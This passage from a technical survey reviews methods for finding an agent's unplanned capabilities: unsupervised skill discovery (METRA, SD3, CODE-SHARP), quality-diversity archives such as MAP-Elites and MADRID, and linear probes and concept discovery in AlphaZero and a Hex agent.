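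Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, tackled this by rewarding distance. Some earlier methods had measured the distance between states directly. That works when a state is a list of coordinates, but the difference between two camera images, pixel by pixel, need not mean much. METRA uses temporal distance, the smallest number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. A network φ places each state on a map with few dimensions, under the rule that states one step apart lie at most one unit apart on the map. A skill z is a direction on this map, and the reward for moving from s to s′ is

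r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the distance the agent covers in direction z. If z has length 1, moving a leg into a pose that is three steps away can earn at most 3 in total, while running to a place 200 steps away can earn up to 200.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. When the input was camera images, only METRA learned varied ways of moving around for a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The coverage score for the walking robots counted the positions they reached, so the results are good evidence that METRA covers more ground but weaker evidence that it finds more kinds of skill.

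Distances on the map are also the same in both directions, so the distance between two states can't exceed the shorter of the two journeys between them. An XLand agent can fall into a chasm in a moment and never get out, yet METRA would have to place the bottom of the chasm close to its edge. The method therefore gives little reward for quick, irreversible changes, which is a drawback for anyone worried about accidents. Park and colleagues suggest that letting the distance differ by direction would solve this.

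Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, separate the regions that skills visit. Their method, SD3, estimates d_z(s), how often skill z visits state s, and rewards the skill by

r = log [ λ d_z(s) / (λ d_z(s) p(z) + Σ d_z′(s) p(z′)) ],

where the sum runs over all the other skills z′. The reward is high in states that the other skills rarely visit. With four skills and λ = 1, a state that only one skill visits earns log 4, the same maximum as in DIAYN. In fact, the whole objective then equals I(S;Z), so it has the same weakness, and Xiao and colleagues warn that each skill may shrink to a single state. They raise λ to weaken the push that separates the skills, and they add a reward for reaching states that are new to the skill itself. During training, the regions expand until they overlap, move apart and expand again.

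### Searching a frozen agent

All of these methods change a policy's weights until its skills are easy to tell apart. If DIAYN learned to build ramps in XLand, a developer would know that XLand's physics and the agent's body allow ramp-building, but not whether DeepMind's agent could do it. DeepMind's agent might also have skills that DIAYN never found. The developer could still use the discovered skills as ideas for probe tasks.

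To audit an existing agent, a developer has to leave its weights alone and vary the situations it faces. In XLand, the agent's goal can play the role of DIAYN's label. The audit could work like this:

1. Freeze the agent's weights, and clear its memory before each episode.
2. Decide what the search may change, such as goals, starting states, worlds and co-players.
3. Decide what to record, such as the position of every object and player at each step.
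4. Run the agent several times in each of a random sample of settings.
5. Train a classifier to guess the setting from the recording. Train another on recordings of a random agent in the same settings, and compare their accuracy.
6. Have a search algorithm alter the settings, and store any that lead to behaviour unlike what is already in the collection.
7. Repeat each stored setting in new worlds to check that the behaviour is reliable, then change one condition at a time to find out what it depends on.
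8. Watch the recordings, name the behaviour and write a probe task for it.

Step 5 needs the random agent because a classifier can sometimes identify the setting without using the agent's behaviour. For example, it can distinguish a world with three cubes from a world with two by counting the cubes, even if the agent does the same thing in both. Accuracy is evidence that the agent responded to the setting only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy on the random agent's recordings. The collection in step 6 is a simple form of the archives that quality-diversity methods sort by behaviour descriptors.

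The closest published work, *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021), tests much simpler agents. Its method gives an agent random pairs of starting and goal states and records the states the agent passes through. An algorithm then translates these states into a vocabulary that the user supplies, with terms such as "next to the monster" and "alive". Each change in the translated record becomes a candidate capability.

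The algorithm then works out when each capability applies. It generates competing descriptions, such as that the monster must be alive beforehand or that it must be dead. It has the agent try to get from one chosen state to another and discards any description that the outcome contradicts. One finished description is roughly that a player next to a living monster can reach a state where the monster is defeated and its square is empty. In a user study, people who had these descriptions predicted the agent's behaviour faster and more accurately than people who had only its basic actions.

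Verma and colleagues prove that, with unlimited random recordings, the algorithm will find every capability that the vocabulary can express. The proof assumes that nothing in the game happens by chance, that the agent sees the whole state, and that it can move between any two states that the vocabulary describes identically. The vocabulary also limits what the algorithm can find. If the vocabulary included "on the upper floor" but no terms for slabs, the list for an XLand agent would include getting upstairs, but not building a ramp to do so.

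The experiments used four small grid games. The agents followed hand-written rules or a standard search algorithm, so none had learned its behaviour. In the recorded games, the agents also pursued outcomes that the user had marked as interesting, so the search was less open than the method allows. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extended the approach to environments with chance events, where the algorithm learns a probabilistic model of what the agent can do.

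Samvelyan's search for weaknesses in football agents covers another part of the audit, because it varied the situations that trained agents faced. Nobody appears to have published a full audit of this kind for an agent like XLand's.

### What the list leaves out

Whether two behaviours count as different skills depends on the classifier's input. When Eysenbach and colleagues wanted the ant to learn to travel, they gave the classifier only the ant's centre of mass, so that different leg poses no longer counted as different skills. In XLand, a classifier given only the agent's final position would treat walking up an existing ramp and building one as the same skill. A classifier given every pixel might treat two behaviours as different skills only because the agent faced a different wall. Park and colleagues also had to adjust the input in METRA's camera experiments, colouring the floor so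 that the walking robots could work out where they were.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, show that maximising mutual information also limits which skills are listed. They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state. The achievable descriptions form a many-sided solid, and each corner represents the best policy for some reward. Methods that maximise mutual information choose only corners, so every skill on an ideal list is the best policy for some reward.

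However, the list will usually leave out most of the corners. With |S| states and |A| actions, there can be up to |A|^|S| corners, but maximising mutual information gives at most |S| distinct skills, apart from special cases. For 10 states and 4 actions, that is at most 10 skills out of as many as 1,048,576 corners. Adding more labels only produces duplicates. In one example with three states, the method finds only two skills.

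XLand has so many states that a limit of |S| skills would hardly matter in practice. The reason for the limit matters more, because maximising mutual information keeps only the behaviours furthest from the average and gives all others a probability of zero. An audit of a frozen agent that kept only the goals that maximised mutual information could therefore discard even a dangerous skill if it lay between two more extreme ones. Storing every reliably different behaviour, as in step 6, avoids this.

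These theorems describe an idealised learner that can choose any policy, and they don't cover distance-based methods such as METRA. The same paper also shows that the visited states, averaged over all the skills, are the best starting point for learning an unknown task if the agent can adapt in a certain idealised way. That supports the usual purpose of skill discovery, which is to prepare an agent for new tasks, but an inventory needs the individual skills rather than their average.

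Distinguishable skills may also be unimportant. In the DIAYN paper, Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference in the states two skills visit is enough to tell them apart. Suppose one agent learns to stand in each of the four corners of a room, and another learns to hide, build a ramp, trap an opponent and fetch a sphere. If the classifier recognises every skill perfectly, both sets of skills earn the same reward of 1.39 per step. Someone still has to watch the skills and decide which matter, and the list gives no estimate of how many others remain unseen.

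### Skills written as programs

*CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) produces a list of skills that people can read from the start. A language model reads a game's source code and writes each skill as a short Python program with a name, a test for success and prerequisites. For example, the program for crafting a stone pickaxe checks whether the agent has wood and stone and is near a crafting table. If the stone is missing, the program switches to an earlier skill, mining stone, which may in turn switch to crafting a wooden pickaxe. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, and all its reward comes from these programs.

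In each round, the model proposes ten skills and writes the code for them. A language-model judge then chooses at most two that seem correct, learnable and new. A copy of the agent trains with these candidates added, and a skill enters the collection only if the agent's success rate on it rises by more than 5 percentage points. The model also rewrites existing skills, for instance to add a missing prerequisite, and keeps a new version if the agent succeeds more often with it.

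The team tested the agents on Craftax-Classic, a simpler version of Craftax with 22 named achievements, after removing all mention of the achievements from the code that the model read. The agents reached a median success rate of 94.8% across the achievements and an average of 67.2%. OMNI and ELLM, two earlier methods in which a language model also proposes goals, had medians of 15.8% and 8.1%. CODE-SHARP's agents made iron tools about 95% of the time and mined diamonds 16% of the time, while agents trained with the earlier methods never did either.

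In a longer run on the full game, CODE-SHARP collected 90 skills on average. A language model combined them into plans for four difficult tasks, and the agent scored 50.5 without training on those tasks. An agent that trained on the game's own rewards and then on each task scored 47.9. Both agents were protected from dying early. One skill was to walk to the edge of the lit area in a dark mine, and another was to place a torch there. By alternating between them, the agent explored the mine. The developers had not planned this strategy but could read it in the code.

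This is much closer to a usable inventory than a set of numbered labels. Developers can search it by name, see which skills depend on which, and measure each skill's success rate. However, some entries are wrong. Bornemann and colleagues froze the agent, ran each skill for at least 150 episodes and compared the programs' success tests with tests they had verified by hand. In Craftax-Classic, 9.6% of the skills had a faulty test. These tests counted a monster as killed when it disappeared, but monsters also disappear when they leave the agent's view. The researchers found no such errors in two other environments.

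The 90 programs may also represent fewer than 90 skills. The team found no exact duplicates in Craftax-Classic, but it did not count near-duplicates.

A more serious problem is that the inventory only covers what the agent trained to do, and the agent may be able to do other things. CODE-SHARP's agents scored zero on three Craftax-Classic achievements: eating a plant, placing a stone and waking up. ELLM's agent managed to wake up 85% of the time. But CODE-SHARP tested each achievement by giving the agent the skill with the most similar name, so a zero could mean either that the agent couldn't do it or that no program in the collection covered it.

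The inventory also depends on the information available to the language model. When the team withheld the source code, the model used recipes from Minecraft, a similar game with different rules. It never wrote working skills for making iron tools or mining diamonds, and the average success rate fell from 73.3% to 62.3% in a comparison that used a smaller model. The median stayed at about 96%, so the agent remained good at most of the achievements but lost the ability to complete others.

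Developers could also use these programs to audit a different agent. Each success test needs only the current and previous states of the game, so developers could run all 90 tests on recordings of any frozen Craftax agent, whatever its goal. The tests would reveal skills that the agent uses without anyone asking for them, but only skills that the language model had written a test for.

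## Quality-diversity archives as maps of behaviour

Unlike CODE-SHARP's success tests, a quality-diversity algorithm doesn't need descriptions of skills. The developer chooses a few ways to measure behaviour, and the algorithm looks for the best example of each combination of measurements. It stores these examples in an archive, which the developer can read as a map. The map has a place for every combination, including those the developer thinks are impossible, so an example in one of those places can reveal a behaviour the developer didn't expect.

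### How MAP-Elites fills a map

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a simple and widely used algorithm of this kind, called MAP-Elites:

1. Choose a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few behaviour descriptors, which are numbers that summarise how the robot behaved.
2. Divide the range of each descriptor into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell.
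3. Generate some random controllers (the programs that move the robot), run them, and put each one in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the best.
4. Pick a stored controller at random, copy it and alter the copy slightly.
5. Run the copy and measure its performance and descriptors.
6. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it performs better than the controller already there, which it then replaces. Otherwise discard it.
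7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until time runs out.

Suppose the robot has two legs, and the descriptors are the share of time each foot touches the ground. Each share can be low (under a third), medium or high (over two-thirds), which gives nine cells. The first seven controllers might go like this:

| Controller | Origin | Left foot | Right foot | Speed (m/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Random | 90% | 80% | 0.5 | Fills high/high |
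| B | Random | 50% | 90% | 0.4 | Fills medium/high |
| C | Copy of A | 80% | 90% | 0.7 | Replaces A |
| D | Copy of B | 50% | 60% | 0.9 | Fills medium/medium |
| E | Copy of D | 10% | 50% | 0.1 | Fills low/medium |
| F | Copy of D | 60% | 50% | 0.8 | Discarded, because D is faster |
| G | Copy of E | 10% | 20% | 0.2 | Fills low/low |

The map now has five filled cells:

| | Right foot low | Right foot medium | Right foot high |
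|---|---|---|---|
| Left foot low | G (0.2) | E (0.1) | empty |
| Left foot medium | empty | D (0.9) | B (0.4) |
| Left foot high | empty | empty | C (0.7) |

A search for speed alone would have discarded E, the slowest controller, and might never have reached G. MAP-Elites kept E because no other controller competed for its cell. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of solutions in one of their maps and found that most came from a nearby parent, but that lineages often crossed long stretches of the map.

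### The robot that walked on its elbows

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used MAP-Elites in *Robots that can adapt like animals* to help a six-legged robot recover from damage. They first built a map of gaits in a simulator. When the real robot lost a leg or a motor, it tried promising gaits from the map until it found one that still worked well, which usually took about a minute.

The map had six descriptors, one per foot, for the share of time that foot touched the ground. Each descriptor could be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. MAP-Elites tested 40 million controllers in about two weeks on a 16-core computer. The finished map held roughly 13,000 gaits.

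One cell was for walking with all six feet off the ground the whole time, and the team assumed it would stay empty. Lehman and colleagues report that MAP-Elites filled it. The team saw on video that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the flip didn't count as contact. The account is first-hand, since all four members of the robot team are among its co-authors. The team's original paper mentions only "more unexpected forms of locomotion", in its video captions.

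The team noticed the gait because the algorithm would keep it even if it was slow, and because they had a firm expectation about that cell. They would have had no firm expectation about most of the other cells. Someone would have to watch the gaits in those cells to learn whether any were surprising, but the map makes this feasible. At five seconds each, 13,000 gaits take about 18 hours to watch, while all 40 million attempts would take more than six years.

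The overall pattern of a map can also reveal a surprise. Mouret and Clune evolved simulated robots made of soft and stiff blocks, and mapped them by how much of the available space they filled and how much stiff material they contained. The map showed a narrow strip of unusually fast robots that filled about 7% of the space. They were all upright sheets one block thick, which moved well because of some quirk in the simulator. Mouret and Clune estimate that ordinary optimisation might have needed hundreds or thousands of runs to reveal this strip.

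### What the descriptors leave out

When two behaviours have the same descriptors, they fall in the same cell, and the archive keeps only the one that performs better. If the descriptors had been the energy used by each leg, a faster upright gait with the same energy use in each leg would have replaced the elbow gait.

Cully and colleagues tested other descriptors, including energy use, body tilt and randomly chosen sets. After 17 trials, damaged robots using these maps had median speeds within 17% of those using the original map. The choice of descriptors therefore mattered little for recovering from damage, but this is weak evidence about whether it matters for finding unexpected behaviours, because two maps can offer equally fast gaits and still contain different kinds of gait.

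A map can leave out useful behaviours, as it did for the team's second robot, an arm with eight joints. The descriptors were the final coordinates of the arm's gripper, and the performance measure favoured bending all the joints by similar amounts. For each point, the map therefore kept only the movement that bent the joints most evenly. For two of the 14 kinds of damage, the movements that would still have worked were not in the map, and the arm reached its target in only 60% and 80% of attempts. Cully and colleagues attribute this mainly to the choice of descriptors.

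Adding descriptors separates more behaviours, but it also multiplies the cells. With b intervals for each of d descriptors, the map has

number of cells = b^d.

If each descriptor is divided into ten intervals, a map has 100 cells with two descriptors, a million with six and 10 billion with ten. The six-legged robot's 40 million trials averaged 2,560 per cell. The same number of trials could fill at most 0.4% of a map with 10 billion cells, and running one trial per cell at the same speed would take almost ten years.

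### Learned descriptors and maps without edges

A developer who does not know which measurements matter can use a neural network to choose them. Antoine Cully introduced AURORA, a method for doing this, in 2019. Janmohamed and Cully (2025) explain how it works in *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces*. AURORA records what happens in each trial, such as the robot's position and joint angles at every step. It typically uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a recording into a few numbers and reconstruct the recording from them. Those numbers become the descriptors.

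The network keeps learning as the search finds more varied behaviour, so the descriptors of stored solutions change. After each round of retraining, AURORA empties the archive and adds the solutions again under their new descriptors. A fixed grid would suit this badly, so the archive usually has no cells. It accepts a new solution if no stored one lies within a distance l, or if the new one performs better than its neighbours. One version controls the size of the archive by adjusting this distance:

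new l = l × (1 + k × (number stored − target number)).

For example, with k = 0.0001 and a target of 5,000 solutions, an archive of 6,000 would increase l by 10%, making it harder for similar solutions to coexist.

Archives without a grid also help when the descriptors are familiar but nobody knows their range. Janmohamed and Cully tested this with a four-legged robot whose descriptors were its final coordinates. Preliminary runs suggested that the robot could get about 60 units from the start along each axis. A grid that stopped at 20 covered only a ninth of that area, while the robot could not reach 44% of a grid that extended to 80. Both grids gave worse results than one with the right limits. Their new archive, which has no grid and needs no limits, scored higher than all three on a measure that combines variety and performance.

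On two standard walking and hopping tasks, however, the archive without a grid covered fewer kinds of behaviour than the grid. Janmohamed and Cully suspect that it is poor at retaining solutions near the edges of the range. This is a serious drawback for anyone looking for surprises, because extreme behaviours lie at the edges. The elbow gait, for example, was in a corner of its map, with all six descriptors at zero.

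Learned descriptors also make a map harder to read. The robot team could predict that a cell would stay empty because they knew what "no feet on the ground" meant. Nobody can make such a prediction about a cell at (1.7, −0.4) when both axes come from a network, and the same coordinates may refer to a different behaviour after retraining.

A partial remedy is to search with learned descriptors and then plot the results on axes that people understand. Janmohamed and Cully scored their archives this way, and their method reached about 80% of the score of one that used the human-chosen descriptors from the start. The new plot separates behaviours only along axes that somebody has chosen, so a developer would still need to watch a sample from the original archive.

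### A map of one agent

Like a list of discovered skills, the six-legged robot's map of thousands of controllers shows what its body can do, but not which of those things an existing agent can do.

Faldor and Flageat (2023), in *MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy*, partly close this gap. While the archive grows, they train one policy to take a desired descriptor as input and produce matching behaviour. On two of their four walking tasks, this policy could reproduce the archive's whole range of behaviours with a similar overall score. But the policy is a new agent trained to cover the map, so a developer with an existing agent still has to freeze it and vary its situation.

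Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) used a MAP-Elites archive to search for weaknesses in TiZero, then the strongest agent for a football video game with 11 players a side. They describe the method, MADRID, in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*. TiZero had trained for 45 days on many machines.

Each entry in MADRID's archive is a starting position for the ball and the 20 outfield players. The ball's position determines which of 160 areas of the pitch the entry belongs to. A third axis lists 51 reference opponents, made up of 48 checkpoints from TiZero's own training and three of the game's built-in bots, so the map has 8,160 cells. In each round, MADRID takes a stored position, shifts the players and ball slightly at random, and plays the new position for up to 128 steps. It keeps the position if the cell is empty or if the position gives TiZero a higher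 regret:

regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V is the average result for the first team named, where a goal scored counts as 1, a goal conceded as −1 and no goal as 0. If the reference team scores against TiZero in three of four attempts and the fourth ends without a goal, its V is 0.75. If TiZero then takes over the same side and scores once and concedes once in four attempts, its V is 0, and the regret is 0.75. Regret is a lower bound on how far TiZero falls short of perfect play, because a perfect team might do better than the reference.

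The search found positions where weaker teams did better than TiZero. TiZero was ineffective close to the opponent's goal, handled the offside rule badly and sometimes scored own goals. Where an earlier checkpoint of TiZero did better, the agent may have lost a skill during training.

Samvelyan and colleagues averaged regret over four repetitions because chance affects the game. Four is a small number for a search that keeps the highest scores. A team that scores from some position a quarter of the time has a 1 in 256 chance of scoring in all four repetitions, and a search that tries many positions will tend to store such lucky results. A developer should therefore replay the stored positions before drawing conclusions.

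In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to robot models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Their search varies 25 numbers, including the positions of objects, the camera and the light. It also repairs scenes that no longer fit the instruction, for example by moving a bowl back next to a plate. The map has 100 by 100 cells. Its two descriptors summarise the model's internal activity at the start of each run, so two scenes can share a cell even if the robot later behaves differently in them.

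The performance measure is the robot's failure rate over four runs, except that Zhao and colleagues enter zero if all four fail. This steers the search towards tasks the robot can sometimes do, which suits their aim of collecting successful runs for further training. But a scene scores zero whether the robot succeeds in all four runs or fails all four. A robot that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all four runs about two-thirds of the time, so the map could easily hide a rare skill.

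Searches without an archive can keep returning to the same discovery. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model of the environment to choose test situations for reinforcement-learning agents. Its strongest version found between 22% and 79% more novel failures than the best competing method, depending on the task. But in one case, 33.0 of the 36.8 failures found on average were exact replays.

All three searches look for failures. To look for unplanned capabilities, a developer could keep the same loop but change what the map measures. For an XLand agent, the descriptors could be how high the agent climbed and how many objects it moved, in worlds without ramps. Each cell would store the world and goal that produced this behaviour most reliably. Climbing to an upper floor would then fill a cell that the developer expected to stay empty. (Other archives store test tasks that language models write.)

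### What an empty cell means

An empty cell on MADRID's map means little, because the search can fill it by putting the ball in that part of the pitch. When the descriptors measure behaviour instead, a cell can be empty because the behaviour is impossible, this kind of search can't reach it, or the search stopped too soon.

A longer search tests the last explanation. The six-legged robot's map had about 10,700 filled cells after 1 million trials and 13,000 after 20 million, so gaits existed for about 2,300 of the cells that were empty early on. After 40 million trials the total was still about 13,000, so more of the same search would probably have filled few of the roughly 2,600 cells still empty.

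A different search can show that an empty cell is reachable, because one working example proves that a behaviour is possible. When Cully and colleagues generated controllers at random, about 7,000 cells were still empty after 20 million trials, and MAP-Elites filled at least 4,300 of those. The developer can also run MAP-Elites several times and compare the gaps, reward closeness to a particular empty cell, or build an example by hand.

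Repeated failure proves much less, because every search may share the same restriction. The six-legged robot had 18 motors, but its controllers always moved the third motor in each leg opposite to the second, to keep the lower leg vertical. The robot may therefore have been capable of gaits that no controller in the search could produce. Learned descriptors can also create false gaps. When Janmohamed and Cully used a fixed grid with a network that kept learning, many cells ended up empty, probably because the descriptors had moved away from the grid.

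The best evidence that a cell can't be filled comes from the definitions of the descriptors. One set that Cully and colleagues tested recorded each leg's share of the total energy. Two legs can't each use three-quarters of the energy, so a cell for that combination will stay empty however long the search runs. Arguments from physical intuition are less reliable, as the elbow gait showed.

When Mouret and Clune score how reliably an algorithm fills a map, they leave out any cell that no run of any algorithm has filled, since it may be impossible to fill. This is fair for comparing algorithms, but a developer who did the same would drop the cells where an undiscovered skill could be.

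A map of many controllers for the same body can help interpret gaps in a single agent's map. If a cell is empty on the agent's map but filled on the other, the body is capable of that behaviour. The agent may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but no reason to use it in any situation the search has tried.

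## Reading learned concepts from an agent's internal activity

A skill that an agent has no reason to use may still leave traces inside its network. As the agent acts, each layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations. A developer can record these and check whether they encode a particular concept, such as "that slab would work as a ramp". An agent can have a concept without having the related skill, but many skills depend on concepts, and an agent that can't tell a usable ramp from a useless one will climb only by luck.

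### Fitting a linear probe

The standard tool is a linear probe, a simple regression that predicts a concept from the activations of one layer. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used such probes to study a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. They worked roughly as follows:

1. Write a function that gives the concept's value in any position. The value can be yes or no (does this player have both bishops?) or a number (how safe is the king?).
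2. Run the network on up to 100,000 positions from human games and record the activations of one layer. In AlphaZero, each of the 20 main layers has 16,384 of them.
3. Find weights w and a constant b that make w·z + b as close as possible to the concept's value c, where z is the list of activations.
4. Measure how well the probe predicts the concept in new positions.
5. Repeat the regression with the network's raw input, a description of the board, in place of z.

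For a numerical concept, step 3 minimises

(1/N) Σ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(Σ|wᵢ| + |b|),

where N is the number of positions. The first part is the average squared error. The second part penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so that the probe relies on few activations. Without it, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit accidents in the training positions. The score on new positions is

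r² = 1 − Σ(cₙ − predictionₙ)² / Σ(cₙ − average)².

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. McGrath and colleagues scale the scores for yes-or-no concepts similarly, so that guessing scores 0.

The comparison in step 5 matters because the board determines all of these concepts, so the network can't add information, only make it easier to read. For example, a probe can read the number of pieces a player has from any layer at any point in training, but it can also read it from the raw input, so its success isn't evidence of what AlphaZero learned. If a probe does much better on the activations than on the input, the network has partly computed the concept.

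McGrath and colleagues also trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that the probes couldn't fit just anything. A network with random weights is another useful comparison, because it also turns the 7,616 numbers that describe the board into 16,384 activations, which may make some concepts easier to read even without training.

### What AlphaZero learned, when and where

AlphaZero's network outputs a value, which predicts the game's result, and a probability for each move. A search then uses these outputs to explore continuations and choose a move. McGrath and colleagues probed only the network. Their concepts were the components of the scoring function in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, plus 116 they wrote themselves.

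They probed every layer at many checkpoints and plotted each concept's scores in what they call a "what-when-where plot", with training time on one axis and network depth on the other. They used the same positions throughout, so any change in a score had to come from the network.

AlphaZero trained for a million steps. At first, a probe could barely predict Stockfish's overall score for a position from the network's activity. Its predictions improved substantially only after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. From 64,000 steps on, the probe's r² at the tenth layer exceeded 0.75, which means its squared errors were less than a quarter of those from always guessing the average. Many other concepts started to become readable at around 32,000 steps, 3% of the way through training, and AlphaZero's choice of opening moves changed rapidly in the same period. A second training run gave similar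 plots.

Some concepts became clearer with depth, all the way to the network's last layer. One was whether the opponent threatens checkmate, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead even without search. Others, including threats in general, peaked in an early layer of the trained network and then faded. The later layers may have used this information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. A developer who probed only the last layer would have underestimated what the network computes.

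These plots show which concepts a probe can read, but not which ones affect AlphaZero's judgement of a position. To study that, McGrath and colleagues reversed the regression and predicted the value output v from six of Stockfish's concepts:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + … + w₆c₆ + b)

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). Material, the strength of the pieces on the board, gained weight first, at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) followed from 32,000 steps on. Space gained weight late and never had much. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, saw a similar order in games between checkpoints before he knew these results, with the grasp of material improving before that of king safety.

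The probes' mistakes were informative too. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all 12 that the probe rated higher for White than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function doesn't need to account for this, because Stockfish's search plays exchanges out before scoring the result. The probe wasn't trained to detect queen captures, so these errors pointed to something in the network that the researchers had not been looking for.

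### Concepts that an agent uses before a probe finds them

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) paired probes with tests of behaviour to study an agent that used AlphaZero's method to play the board game Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. One of the nine concepts studied was the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other.

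For the probes, they generated 2,500 boards per concept. As a control, they also trained probes on copies of these boards with the cells all shuffled in the same way, which kept all the information but destroyed the patterns that matter in Hex. They then subtracted the control probes' accuracy from that of the original probes. For most of the behavioural tests, they built 100 boards per concept on which the agent would lose unless it used the concept correctly.

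Lovering and colleagues found that the agent began to use concepts before its network represented them. Across 21 checkpoints, the agent's results on the behavioural tests began to improve before the probe results did. They attribute this to the search, which discovers a winning reply by trying moves out. The network learns the concept later because it is trained to predict the moves the search prefers. A developer who relied only on probes would have concluded that some checkpoints lacked a skill that the agent, with its search, was already beginning to show.

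Some evidence suggests that a concept can also be present without affecting play. The correct move gained strength relative to the alternatives well before the agent reliably chose it. "Dead cells" are a less clear case. Filling one can't affect who wins, yet the fully trained agent still wasted moves this way in 25% of these tests. The probes detected this concept less well than most others, so the agent may have learned it only partly. It also had little reason to avoid dead cells once a game's result was settled.

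AlphaZero's network may be another case. From the network's early layers, probes could read Stockfish's imbalance measure, which compares the two players' combinations of pieces. But this measure contributed almost nothing to predicting the network's value output. The network may still have used it to compute something else.

### Finding concepts that nobody has named

A linear probe needs labelled examples, so somebody has to think of the concept first. McGrath and colleagues therefore also tried a method that needs no labels, called non-negative matrix factorisation. They treated a layer's activations as a table Z with a row of 256 numbers for each square of the board, and approximated it as

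Z ≈ ΩF.

F contains 36 patterns of activation, called factors, and Ω records how strongly each factor is present on each square. Neither may contain negative numbers, so factors cannot cancel each other out. A person can guess what a factor represents by looking at which squares it marks in a range of positions.

One factor in the third layer appeared to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Another seemed to mark good moves, such as capturing an undefended queen. But the 20 layers gave 720 factors, and most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. Like AURORA's learned descriptors, the factors are candidates that people still have to interpret.

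Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went further and looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero has and people may not. They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference, and looked for a vector v with few non-zero entries that satisfies

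v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations along the preferred and rejected lines. If the concept is something to avoid, the inequality is reversed.

This produces many vectors, and some describe familiar ideas or apply to only one position. The first filter tests whether a concept is teachable. Schut and colleagues took an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that best illustrated the concept. They trained this student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. If the concept is teachable, this training should help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

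The second filter checks for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They extracted the main directions in which each set varied, tried to rebuild the concept's vector from the same number of directions from each set, and calculated

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games.

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they used, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

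The novelty filter can let through ideas that are rare in human games but already well known. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated the bishop, while a grandmaster moved the bishop directly to the retreat square. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players already know the trick of provoking the pawn. They think the new element may be a later queen sacrifice that works only because the pawn has moved.

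Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to the following scores:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
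| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but the samples are small, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. No comparison group studied unrelated puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from practice with AlphaZero's style or from easier puzzles in the final round. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the grandmasters sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but chose another.

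Schut and colleagues come closer than the others discussed here to finding an unplanned capability by looking inside an agent. Their method depends on their agent's search, which supplies a rejected alternative for every choice. An XLand agent has no such search, but a developer could try comparing its activations in successful episodes with those in similar failed ones.

### A map of an XLand agent's internal states

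Stooke and colleagues studied their XLand agent's internal activity with a Kohonen network, which places similar activation patterns close together on a flat map. They collected activations from 30,000 episodes and made separate maps for three parts of the agent's network: its memory, the part that processes the goal, and the part that combines the two. They built the maps without labels, then coloured each point by how often a given property was true there, such as the agent holding an object.

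To decide whether a map contained a property, they tried to predict the property from a state's place on the map and calculated the balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of true cases recognised + share of false cases recognised).

The property counted as present if balanced accuracy reached 80%. This measure prevents rare properties from looking easy to predict. If a property holds in only 10% of states, always answering "no" is right 90% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

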